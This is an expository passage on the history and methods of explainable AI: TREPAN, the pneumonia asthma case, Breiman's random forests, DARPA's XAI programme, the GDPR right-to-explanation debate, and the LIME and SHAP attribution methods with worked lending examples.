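By the mid-1990s several groups had tried to turn trained networks into rules. Some of their methods needed a network with a special design or training procedure. Others treated each intermediate sum as a switch that was either on or off, and tended to produce far too many rules to read. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) describes TREPAN, a program that works without examining the inside of the network. It runs the network on many examples and fits a surrogate model of the whole network to the results. The surrogate is a decision tree, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions.

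TREPAN first replaces the true answers in the training data with the network's outputs. For the bank, it would replace the record of who repaid with the network's decisions about whom to approve. It then looks for the question that best separates approvals from refusals, perhaps whether debt takes less than 30% of income, and splits the applicants into two branches by their answers. To choose which branch to extend next, it multiplies the share of cases that reach each branch by the share of those cases on which the tree and the network disagree. A branch that 40% of applicants reach, with 10% disagreement, scores 0.04, so TREPAN extends it before one that 10% reach, with 30% disagreement, which scores 0.03.

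Ordinary tree-growing programs run short of data because every question divides the examples again. TREPAN can generate more examples. If only 20 applicants reach a branch, it creates others who would also reach it and runs the network on them, so that it has at least 1,000 cases for choosing the next question. It draws the values for these applicants one feature at a time, so some of them may have combinations of features that no real person would have. A question can also test whether at least two of three conditions hold, which keeps the tree short. A branch stops growing when the network gives nearly every case there the same output, and in the experiments the whole tree stopped growing at 15 questions.

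Craven and Shavlik tested the trees on data that neither the networks nor the trees had used in training. The tasks were to detect heart disease, to recognise promoters (DNA sequences where the copying of a gene begins), to recognise DNA regions that code for proteins, and to identify a member of Congress's party from their votes.

| Task | Network accuracy | Accuracy of an ordinary tree | Accuracy of TREPAN's tree | TREPAN's agreement with the network |
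| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees beat the ordinary ones on every task, although the difference on the promoters task was not statistically significant. They were also smaller. On the protein coding task, they averaged 10 questions, compared with 155 for the ordinary trees. Craven and Shavlik used a tree's size to judge how easily people could understand it and did not test any readers.

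They considered the trees close approximations of the networks. On the promoter task, however, the network misclassified 9.4% of the test sequences, and since there were only two possible answers, the published figures imply that the tree classified about 60% of those sequences correctly. Studying the tree would therefore not have revealed most of the network's errors.

### The asthma rule

In the 1990s a Pittsburgh research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods, training them on 9,847 patients and testing them on another 4,352. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models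 in the project. On one dataset they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. The score is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor.

The project decided not to use the networks on patients because of a rule that another method had produced. That method learned readable rules from the data, and one of them was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the records because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment brought their death rate below average. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home.

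Accuracy tests could not reveal the danger. The test patients came from the same records as the training patients and had received the same care, so predicting a low risk for asthma patients raised a model's score.

The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew several ways to remove it. But they worried that a network might contain other patterns of this kind that they could not find. If pregnant women had also received extra care, for example, a network might have treated pregnancy as a sign of low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could see the weight for asthma and change it.

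Caruana and colleagues returned to the larger of the project's datasets with a model designed to be both accurate and readable. It resembles a scorecard, except that each feature has a curve where a scorecard has a short list of points:

risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + ... + f(age, cancer) + ...

The terms at the end cover pairs of features, and the model had ten of them alongside 46 single features. A baseline score of −2.2 means about a 10% chance of death. A fever above 41.5°C adds roughly a point, raising the chance to about 23%. On the ranking measure, the model scored 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. Neural networks had outscored logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, so the readable model achieved much of the same improvement.

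The asthma pattern appeared again, in a graph that a doctor could redraw or delete. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care. Nobody had noticed the latter two patterns in the 1990s. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, explains that the old rule learner had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, although the neural network had probably learned the same things about them. The researchers had been using the rules to look for faults in the neural network, so they could find only the faults that both models shared.

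A graph can show a pattern without explaining what caused it. In the 2015 model, risk jumped at around age 86. Caruana and colleagues thought this might be because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, consciously or not, or it might be an accident of the data. They suggested training the model on another sample to see whether the jump persisted. A model's size can also make it hard to understand. Their second model, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had more than 4,000 terms, and they illustrated it with the six largest terms for each of three patients.

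### Breiman's case for accuracy

Leo Breiman, a statistician at Berkeley, thought his profession valued readable models too highly. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, complained that statisticians assumed a simple equation had generated their data and then drew conclusions from its coefficients. In one of his examples, a well-known statistician studied whether a university paid women less by fitting a linear regression to faculty salaries, using gender and 25 measures of academic performance. The coefficient for gender was statistically significant, and people accepted it as strong evidence of discrimination. Breiman objected that analysts gave little thought to whether a linear equation could have produced such data. The coefficients showed how the university treated women only if the equation resembled the way salaries were really set.

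Breiman preferred to judge a model by how well it predicted new cases. His own method, the random forest, grows many decision trees with some randomness in each and combines their votes. On a test of recognising letters, a single tree was wrong 12.4% of the time and a forest 3.4%. He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He advised researchers to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why". He thought simple models were generally less accurate, but Rudin (2025) disputes this in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. The pneumonia data support Rudin, since the readable model there also outscored a random forest.

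Breiman used a technique now called permutation importance to find out which variables a random forest relied on. The analyst measures the model's error rate on cases it was not trained on, then shuffles the values of one variable among those cases and measures the error rate again. The more the error rate rises, the more the model depended on that variable.

Breiman tried this on records of 155 hepatitis patients with 19 variables. Predicting that everyone would survive gave an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression had an error rate of 17.4%, and variables 7 and 11 had the largest coefficients relative to their uncertainty. With only those two variables, its error rate rose to 22.9%, worse than predicting survival for everyone. The forest's error rate was 12.3%, and shuffling identified variables 12 and 17 as important. A forest with only one of these had an error rate of 14.3%, and using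 both did not lower it because they carried nearly the same information.

Such overlap makes discrimination harder to detect. If a lender's model uses both race and postcode, shuffling race leaves the postcodes in place, so the predictions may hardly change. Permutation importance also measures only lost accuracy, so an auditor cannot use it to find out which group a variable helps or harms. A variable that harms a small group may barely affect the overall error rate.

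Breiman also pointed out that many different models can fit the same data. He trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal error, each giving a different picture of the data. He named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. An explanation of one network may therefore be wrong about another that makes equally good predictions from the same records, so someone auditing a lender needs the model that the lender actually uses.

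### "Explainable AI" in an army training game

The term "explainable AI", which the US defence research agency DARPA later used for a large programme, appeared in 2004 in work that involved no trained model. In *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004) used it for part of Full Spectrum Command, a game in which an army captain directs about 120 simulated soldiers in urban combat. After a mission, the captain could replay it, click on a soldier and choose from a menu of questions about the soldier's platoon, such as what its task was. The software generated answers by filling in English sentences from a log of the tasks it had assigned. MYCIN was one of the systems that inspired the work, and the game shared a limitation that Clancey had found in MYCIN. Its answers could include the requirement that a platoon surround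 a building before entering it, but not the reason for that requirement.

Early versions also explained what squads and smaller teams were doing. The developers removed this feature, partly to keep the captain's attention on platoons and partly because the explanations revealed departures from army doctrine that players would not have noticed just by watching the soldiers.

### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

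Permutation importance describes a model as a whole. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) aimed to explain single predictions from any kind of model. Earlier general methods hid one input at a time and measured how the prediction changed. The paper showed that this fails for a model that outputs 1 if either of two inputs is 1. When both are 1, hiding either one doesn't change the prediction, so the method assigns no importance to either input. Likewise, if a lender's model refused anyone with either of two proxies for race, the method would assign no importance to either proxy for applicants who had both.

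They solved this by considering every combination of known and hidden inputs. In the example, with both inputs hidden and each equally likely to be 0 or 1, the chance that the output is 1 is 3/4. Knowing both raises it to 1, and the method divides the increase of 1/4 equally, giving each input 1/8. The division follows the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that SHAP later made popular.

One of their examples was a woman travelling third class on the Titanic. A simple probability model gave her a 67% chance of survival, compared with 32% for passengers overall. Her sex raised the estimate most, and her class lowered it. A neural network gave her a lower chance because it put much more weight on class. The method describes what a model has learned, whether or not that is true of the world, so for a model trained on random data it showed the meaningless patterns the model had picked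 up.

The number of combinations doubles with each extra feature, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimated the contributions from random samples. Most explanations then took less than a minute on a laptop, but with 279 features, explaining a single prediction from one model took more than an hour.

### Heat maps for image networks

In 2012 a neural network won a contest to recognise objects in photographs from the ImageNet collection, with an error rate of 16.4% against 26.1% for the runner-up. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wrote in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* that researchers had little insight into how such networks did so well, and so could design better ones only by trial and error.

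One of their tests checked whether a network recognised an object or merely its surroundings. They covered part of a photograph with a grey square, then moved the square around, recording the probability the network gave the correct label at each position. They plotted these probabilities as a heat map to show which regions mattered. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's top label became "tennis ball".

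Zeiler and Fergus also looked at which parts of a picture most strongly activated a late layer of the network. In a photograph of a car, some lettering produced the strongest response in that layer, but covering the wheel had more effect on the label. A strong response inside a network therefore did not reliably show what its output depended on.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, found a faster way to draw such a map. They calculated how much the score for a label would change if each pixel changed very slightly:

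importance of a pixel = |change in score / change in pixel|

This ratio differs from one photograph to the next, but a single backward pass through the network, the same calculation used in training, gives it for all the pixels at once. Simonyan and colleagues tested the maps by using them to locate objects in photographs. The maps failed on 46.4% of the test images, compared with 29.9% for the winner of that year's contest, but the network had been trained only on labels, without any object positions.

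Because the formula ignores whether the change is positive or negative, a bright pixel may count for the label or against it. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a review of this research, calls the subjectivity of such pictures a major limitation, since the inventors of the methods usually interpreted them by eye. A heat map also shows where a network is sensitive but not what it detects there. If the bright area in a photograph of a job applicant is the face, the network may be responding to a smile, glasses or skin colour.

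## How explainable AI became a research field, 2015 to 2018

Until about 2015, most people who asked how a trained model had reached its output were researchers, often the ones who had built it. Over the next three years, the US military began funding research into explanations, lawyers argued over whether European law required them, and researchers who studied discrimination became interested in them. "Explainable AI", van Lent's term for the software in an army training game, became the name of a field.

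### DARPA's call for proposals

DARPA began planning its explainable AI programme in 2015 and spent a year consulting researchers. It published the call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, on 10 August 2016. The agency described the problem of explaining AI as partly a result of AI's success, because trained models worked better than the early systems but were harder to explain.

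The programme was meant for people who have to act on a system's output. In TechTalks' *Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence*, David Gunning, the programme's first manager, recalls an intelligence analyst whose software recommended items to investigate. She had to put her name on any recommendation she passed on, and would be blamed if it was wrong. The other intended user was an operator who tests autonomous systems, such as drones, and decides which missions they can handle.

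DARPA wanted such users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. To trust a system appropriately, the analyst also needed to know which recommendations to reject. DARPA told bidders in its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) that an explanation had to give an understandable rationale for the decision but did not have to persuade the user. The MYCIN team, by contrast, had counted persuasion among the purposes of explanation. DARPA's stated aims did not include detecting discrimination.

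DARPA's call suggested three ways to make models explainable. The first was to change how neural networks learn, so that they pick up features people can name, or to train a second network to put the first one's decisions into words. A slide in Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017) shows a system that labels a bird a downy woodpecker and outputs the explanation that it is black and white with a red spot on its crown. That describes the bird well whether or not the first network used the red spot. The second approach was to build interpretable models, such as lists of rules learned from data. The third was to fit a surrogate to a finished model, as TREPAN had done twenty years earlier. DARPA's example was LIME, which was then only a few months old.

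### How the programme worked

DARPA expected to fund eight to twelve development teams at roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year each. It chose 11, which at those rates would have cost between $35 million and $88 million over four years. Work began in May 2017. Each team needed expertise in both machine learning and designing software for people to use. A twelfth team, made up of psychologists, advised the others on what makes an explanation effective, and the Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation.

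Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), say that the agency chose "explainable" over "interpretable" partly to reflect this interest in psychology. They also describe the planned experiments, in which people would do a task with a system that explained every decision, with the same system giving partial explanations or none, and with a standard system that could not explain its decisions. The evaluators would then compare how satisfied the users were, how well they predicted the system's behaviour in new situations, how well they did the task, and whether they knew when to trust the system.

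None of these measures tested faithfulness directly. An explanation that misdescribed a system would probably make users worse at predicting it, but they might still find the explanation satisfying. The first experiments also bore little resemblance to an analyst's work. Gunning told TechTalks that most of the subjects were college students or people who did small online jobs for pay, and one team worked on explaining a simulated system that searched for lost hikers in a national park.

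### What DARPA thought it had achieved

*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) is a retrospective by people who managed, evaluated or advised the programme, but it is frank about what did not work. The psychologists were supposed to build a computational model that could predict how effective an explanation would be. This proved "a bridge too far", so they produced descriptive models instead. DARPA had also planned to test the teams on common problems, but decided it would learn more from a wide variety of tasks. The evaluators scored how well each team had designed its user studies, which probably improved the studies, but without common problems the results cannot show which team's method worked best.

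About 12,700 people took part in the experiments, some 10,800 of them without a researcher guiding them. Gunning and colleagues considered user studies the best way to assess explanations, but thought researchers still needed better-established and easier-to-use measures. They found no method of explanation that suited everyone. They pointed out that a doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board.

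DARPA's programme began by assuming that the most accurate models are the hardest to explain, as Breiman had believed. Its chart of this trade-off placed neural networks at one end and decision trees at the other, but the chart was "notional", meaning that nobody had measured the positions. By 2021 Gunning and colleagues had some evidence against a strict trade-off. Training a system to produce explanations as well as answers sometimes improved its performance, because it had more to learn from.

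They also credited the programme with stimulating research outside it. This is plausible given the publicity, since Gunning's slides from November 2017 list 14 press articles on the subject from the previous eight months. Demand for explainable AI also came from Europe, where it had little to do with soldiers or analysts.

### Whether European law grants a right to explanation

In 2016 the European Union approved the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main law on personal data, which took effect in 2018. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, told computer scientists that the law would restrict automated decisions that significantly affect people and would "effectively create" a right to ask for an explanation of such decisions. They saw this as an opportunity to design explainable algorithms that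 avoided discrimination.

Newspapers, researchers and government bodies repeated the claim about a right to explanation. *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, argued that the claim was wrong. It first distinguishes an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of one decision. The applicant in the first section scored 390 when the bank required 400. Before the application, the bank could explain that it scores income, debt and time in the job, and that a low score may lead to refusal. Only afterwards could it tell this applicant how many points each contributed. The paper acknowledges that the timing matters less for simple models that the provider fully discloses, since applicants can then work out their own results in advance.

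They then looked for a right to the second kind of explanation in three parts of the law:

- Article 22 covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It requires safeguards, but the article itself does not mention explanation. Recital 71, part of the law's introductory text, does mention a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", but recitals are not binding.
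- Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to notify people of automated decision-making and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Wachter and colleagues took this to mean general information, which an organisation can provide before there is any decision to explain.
- Article 15 lets people request such information themselves. Wachter and colleagues thought it too covered only how the system works, judging from how an earlier European law with a similar right had worked in practice.

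In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR gave people only a limited "right to be informed" about automated decisions. An earlier draft of the law had included a right to an explanation of specific decisions, and they thought lawmakers had left it out of the final text on purpose. Even if Recital 71, which mentions such a right, were binding, the right would cover few decisions, because Article 22 applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. A bank might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each loan refusal.

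In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, Selbst and Powles (2017) accepted that no provision of the GDPR is labelled a "right to explanation", but they denied that the right was "illusory". They found it in Articles 13 to 15, which Wachter and colleagues had read as a right to general information.

How much a bank must explain therefore depends largely on the word "meaningful". If the bank only has to describe its system accurately, it could say that a neural network weighs 200 facts about each applicant. If the information has to be meaningful to the applicant, that description is probably not enough, because a rejected applicant could not use it to find a mistake or challenge the refusal. The wording supports either reading, although the deleted draft is evidence for the narrower one. European courts took up the question years later.

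Other lawyers doubted that such a right would do much good. In the subtitle of *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), Edwards and Veale ask whether people need a "right to better decisions" instead. Open Rights Group's *Machine learning and the right to explanation in GDPR* describes Edwards and Veale's worry about a "transparency fallacy", in which people get an illusion of control rather than a practical way to stop harmful uses of their data. American refusal letters support this worry about discrimination, since applicants cannot tell from them how the lender treats other groups.

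The dispute also influenced the technical research. Later in 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell published *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. It repeats that the GDPR contains no binding right to explanation and proposes a kind of explanation that organisations could give without revealing how their models work.

### Workshops on fairness, accountability and transparency

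Researchers worried about discrimination had started meeting before either the DARPA programme or the GDPR. The first workshop on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency in Machine Learning took place in 2014. It became a regular event and grew into a conference, established in 2017 and now called FAccT. In *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) trace the interest in bias to data mining, the Pisa researchers' field. They credit the later growth of that interest to legal scholars, who argued that trained models could violate discrimination law, and to investigations such as the news organisation ProPublica's report on racial inequalities in a tool used before trial.

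According to Dean and colleagues, researchers took up explainability in the same period because they were concerned about procedure. Demographic parity and equal error rates are about results, and solving one problem does not solve the other. A person might accept that a bank's approval rates are equal and still object to a refusal that nobody can explain or let them contest. A bank could also explain every refusal clearly and approve far fewer people from one group. The workshops covered both problems and used the word "accountability" for both.

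The researchers also seem to have read less of each other's work than their shared agenda might suggest. Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, collected 5,199 papers on explaining AI and counted which works they cited. Of the computer science papers' citations to works classed as law, 44.4% went to a single article, *Accountable Algorithms*. Judging by the published percentages, there may have been as few as 54 such citations in total.

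That count probably misses some legal work, since the database Jacovi used had filed Goodman and Flaxman's paper under mathematics. Among the mathematics papers cited in mathematical work on XAI, only two had a larger share of the citations than theirs, and both were standard works on statistical methods. At least one legal claim had become a common reason for doing technical research, even though lawyers disputed it.

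### The French study of the field

Nicolas Berkouk, Mehdi Arfaoui and Romain Pialat work for the CNIL, the French data protection authority, which helps enforce the GDPR. They wanted to know why a decade of research on XAI had produced thousands of papers but no agreement on which methods to use or how to judge them. Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025), in *Why take an interest in the sociology of xAI science?*, analysed more than 16,000 publications and reported four main findings:

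- From 2016, the use of terms such as "explainable AI" grew suddenly and gradually displaced "interpretability".
- Of the 100 most-cited authors in XAI, nearly 60% had published nothing on deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) before they joined the field.
- Of the 100 most-cited authors in AI as a whole, only 10 appeared in the XAI collection at all.
- The share of review articles was at least five times as high as in comparable topics in computer science.

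Berkouk and colleagues hypothesize that XAI is a "frontier" between the people who develop AI and everyone who makes demands of them. Regulators want compliance, users want reasons to trust a system, and critics want accountability. XAI researchers respond to each demand with new methods, while the leading developers of neural networks continue largely undisturbed. The researchers thus absorb criticism that might otherwise reach those developers, and are too busy responding to build foundations for their own field. Berkouk and colleagues stress that no one planned this, and they present the hypothesis as still unconfirmed.

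### How well the evidence supports the hypothesis

There is good evidence that outside demand helped explainable AI become a research field. DARPA wrote that AI's usefulness would be limited unless systems could explain themselves, and Goodman and Flaxman recommended research on explanation in response to a new law. Berkouk and colleagues found similar motives in the most-cited papers, many of which present explanation as necessary for people to accept AI.

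It is hard to say which demand mattered most. Berkouk and colleagues connect the change in vocabulary with DARPA's programme. Its teams only began work in May 2017, so it cannot have funded the papers of 2016, though its call for proposals may have spread the name. A graph of papers per year cannot separate the programme's influence from other causes, because the EU approved the GDPR and LIME appeared in 2016 too, while neural networks were spreading rapidly.

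Some of the growth may also reflect new names for existing kinds of research. Pialat (2024), in *A new project on explainable artificial intelligence*, lists the team's search phrases, which include "explainable AI", "XAI" and "model interpretability". The titles of the papers on TREPAN, on Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method and on Simonyan's heat maps contain none of the listed phrases. The list also omits "interpretable machine learning", which Jacovi did search for, and this could make the older vocabulary look rarer than it was. Jacovi warns that the terms researchers use to identify their work as XAI are much newer than the research itself.

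The finding about newcomers has several possible explanations. Deep learning only became prominent after 2012, so a researcher with twenty years of work on decision trees or data mining would count as having no background in it, but would hardly be new to AI. DARPA had also asked for psychologists and interface designers. Jacovi found especially rapid growth in medical papers, and many of the researchers who wrote them may have wanted explanations for their own work rather than a way to answer critics.

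Only 10 of AI's 100 most-cited authors had worked on XAI, but XAI is a small specialty. Pialat's figures from OpenAlex, a database of research papers, give about 18,500 papers on XAI and 3.5 million on AI, or roughly one in 190. An author who wrote 100 papers on randomly chosen AI topics would have about a 40% chance of including at least one on XAI, so 10% is low by that standard. But researchers don't choose topics at random, and leading researchers may be just as rare in other specialties of this size. Berkouk and colleagues give no figure for another specialty to compare.

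The many review articles propose competing ways to classify the methods, which suggests that researchers have trouble agreeing on categories. But many reviews are also to be expected when doctors, lawyers and engineers enter a field at the same time and need an introduction.

Berkouk and colleagues compare XAI with research on fairness. They say that fairness researchers have proved theorems about which goals cannot be met together, and that these results have shaped the questions researchers ask. Journalists and lawyers had pressed for fairness research too, so outside pressure alone cannot explain why XAI lacks agreed foundations. The difference may lie partly in the subject. Fairness researchers can define a measure as a comparison of rates and then prove things about it. An explanation has to match the model and also make sense to a particular person, and researchers disagree about how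 to measure either.

The claim that XAI shields AI developers from criticism has the least support, because the study's data cover papers and their authors, not what happened to the criticism. The share of reviews could be equally high whether explanations reassured regulators or regulators ignored them. To test the claim, researchers would need to follow particular disputes and see whether regulators, customers or courts dropped their objections once a company offered an explanation. In a discrimination dispute, they could check whether the company had offered explanations to people who had asked it to compare results between groups.

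## LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations appeared in 2016 and 2017 and became the standard tools of the new field. LIME was meant to help people decide whether to trust a model, SHAP to settle which of several attribution methods to use, and counterfactual explanations to help people respond to decisions made about them. None was designed to find discrimination, but auditors later used all three for that purpose.

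### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) started from a problem the pneumonia researchers had also met, which is that a model can do well on test data and still rely on patterns that will not hold elsewhere. One of its examples was a program that classified messages from online discussion groups as being about Christianity or atheism. The program was right about 94% of the test messages, but it relied partly on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, it was right 57.3% of the time, not much better than guessing.

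LIME explains one prediction at a time and never looks inside the model. For a message, it takes four steps:

1. Delete words at random to make thousands of altered copies of the message.
2. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
3. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts those outputs from the words each copy has kept, using only a handful of words.

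The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. For a photograph, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

In mathematical terms, LIME looks for the simple model g that makes this sum as small as possible:

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the opaque model and x is the case to explain. The first term measures how badly g imitates f near x:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]²

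The sum runs over the altered copies z, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which words remain in each copy. The weight πₓ(z) equals exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ is a width the user chooses. A copy at distance σ counts 37% as much as the original, and one twice as far away counts 2%. The last term, Ω(g), penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to rule out any model with more than a fixed number of words.

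The width of the local region can change the explanation. Suppose a lender's score rises by 4 points for every $1,000 of income up to $50,000 and is flat after that, and an applicant earns $48,000. A straight line fitted to the scores for incomes within $2,000 of the applicant's has a slope of 4 points per $1,000. If the line gives equal weight to all incomes within $20,000, the slope is about 2.3, because much of that range is flat. The formula does not determine which width is right. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* similarly criticizes local models because they can give widely varying estimates of a variable's importance even when there is only one variable.

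Ribeiro and colleagues checked LIME's faithfulness on models simple enough that they knew which words mattered. These models used at most ten words to judge a product review, and LIME identified more than 90% of those words on average. LIME may fail on models that are harder to explain. For example, if a model calls a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tint, greying out patches will not reveal the reason, since the tint is in every patch.

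### Huskies, wolves and snow

In the best-known test of LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture.

The researchers who developed LIME showed ten predictions from a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were correct, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing the same photographs with LIME's explanations.

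| | Before explanations | After explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The second row is the stronger evidence, because the students named the actual fault. The fall in trust is harder to interpret because there was no good classifier for comparison, and the explanations might have made the students more sceptical of any classifier. Snow was also an easy fault to recognise, since it clearly isn't part of a wolf. A loan officer who sees "postcode" or "years in job" in an explanation can't tell as easily whether the feature belongs there.

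One explanation reveals little about a whole model, and few people will read hundreds, so Ribeiro and colleagues added a procedure that picks a small set of cases whose explanations together cover as many important features as possible. This procedure helped people without expertise in machine learning choose which of two text classifiers would work on new web pages. When measuring a feature's importance, however, the procedure ignores whether its coefficients are positive or negative. An auditor could therefore learn that postcodes matter in many decisions, but would have to check the individual explanations to see whom they help or harm.

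### SHAP and the Shapley value

By 2017 there were several ways to attribute a prediction to its inputs, and they often disagreed. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that six of them, including LIME, had the same form. Each started from a base value and added one number for every feature present. Lundberg and Lee argued that only one way of choosing those numbers, using Shapley values, had all the properties a user would want. Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already used Shapley values to explain predictions.

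Suppose a lender's model uses only income and postcode, and produces a score between 0 and 1. The calculation needs the expected score for one applicant when neither feature is known, when only one is, and when both are:

| What is known about the applicant | Expected score |
| --- | --- |
| Neither feature | 0.50 |
| Income only | 0.60 |
| Postcode only | 0.55 |
| Both features | 0.75 |

The two features together raise the score by 0.25, and the question is how to divide that between them. If income comes first, it adds 0.10 and postcode then adds 0.15. If postcode comes first, it adds 0.05 and income then adds 0.20. The Shapley value averages over the orders:

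income = (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15

postcode = (0.15 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.10

For n features, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

In this formula, φᵢ is the attribution for feature i, S is a set of other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known. The sum covers every possible S, including the empty set. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before feature i. With two features, that share is one half for every S.

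*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists the four properties, or axioms, that together single out the Shapley value:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score, here 0.25.
- Symmetry: two features that contribute equally to every set get equal attributions.
- Uninformativeness: a feature that never changes the expected score gets zero.
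- Additivity: if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

Lundberg and Lee used a different set of properties. Local accuracy is much the same as efficiency, and missingness gives zero attribution to any feature absent from the case. Consistency requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of other features. They proved that only the Shapley value meets all three, so LIME, whose weights were chosen by judgment, must sometimes violate at least one.

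Despite these guarantees, Shapley values do not show whether features interact, which an auditor might need to know. Income alone adds 0.10 and postcode alone adds 0.05, but together they add 0.25. The Shapley value splits the extra 0.10 equally between them, giving income 0.15 and postcode 0.10. A model in which income always added 0.15 and postcode always added 0.10 would get the same attributions. Someone who saw only the two numbers could not tell whether the lender treated a postcode differently depending on the applicant's income.

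### Calculating the values

There are usually too many sets of features to check, so software estimates the values, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko did. Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's procedure could do this with different weights. Their version, Kernel SHAP, fits a linear model to the expected scores for different sets of known features, giving the most weight to very small and very large sets. In the lender's case, the model must match the scores of 0.50 with nothing known and 0.75 with everything known, so the two attributions must total 0.25. The scores for income alone and postcode alone would give attributions of 0.10 and 0.05, which total only 0.15. The closest fit adds 0.05 to each, giving 0.15 and 0.10 again.

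For a linear formula, a common version of SHAP calculates each feature's attribution as its coefficient times the applicant's value minus the average value. For the applicant who scored 390, this gives the same numbers as the comparison made for the refusal letter, which also used the average applicant.

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether the Shapley value matched people's intuitions by asking participants to divide up the credit in two stories. In one, a sickness score was 5 if a patient had either a fever or a cough, but only 2 if the patient had both. In the other, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together won $5, a dollar for each correct answer by the best of them. The Shapley value divides this prize into $3, $2 and nothing. The participants' answers agreed with SHAP much more than with LIME or a third method. The participants knew how the score and the prize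 worked, so the test shows that they found the division reasonable, but it doesn't show that the division would help anyone understand a model whose workings they could not see.

### Filling in the missing features

The expected score "with only income known" hides a difficulty. The lender's model needs a postcode to produce any score, so the software has to fill one in, and it can do so in two ways. The marginal version draws postcodes from all applicants, whatever their income. The conditional version draws them only from applicants with the same income as the person in question:

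marginal: v(S) = average of f, with the unknown features drawn from everyone

conditional: v(S) = average of f, with the unknown features drawn from people who match on S

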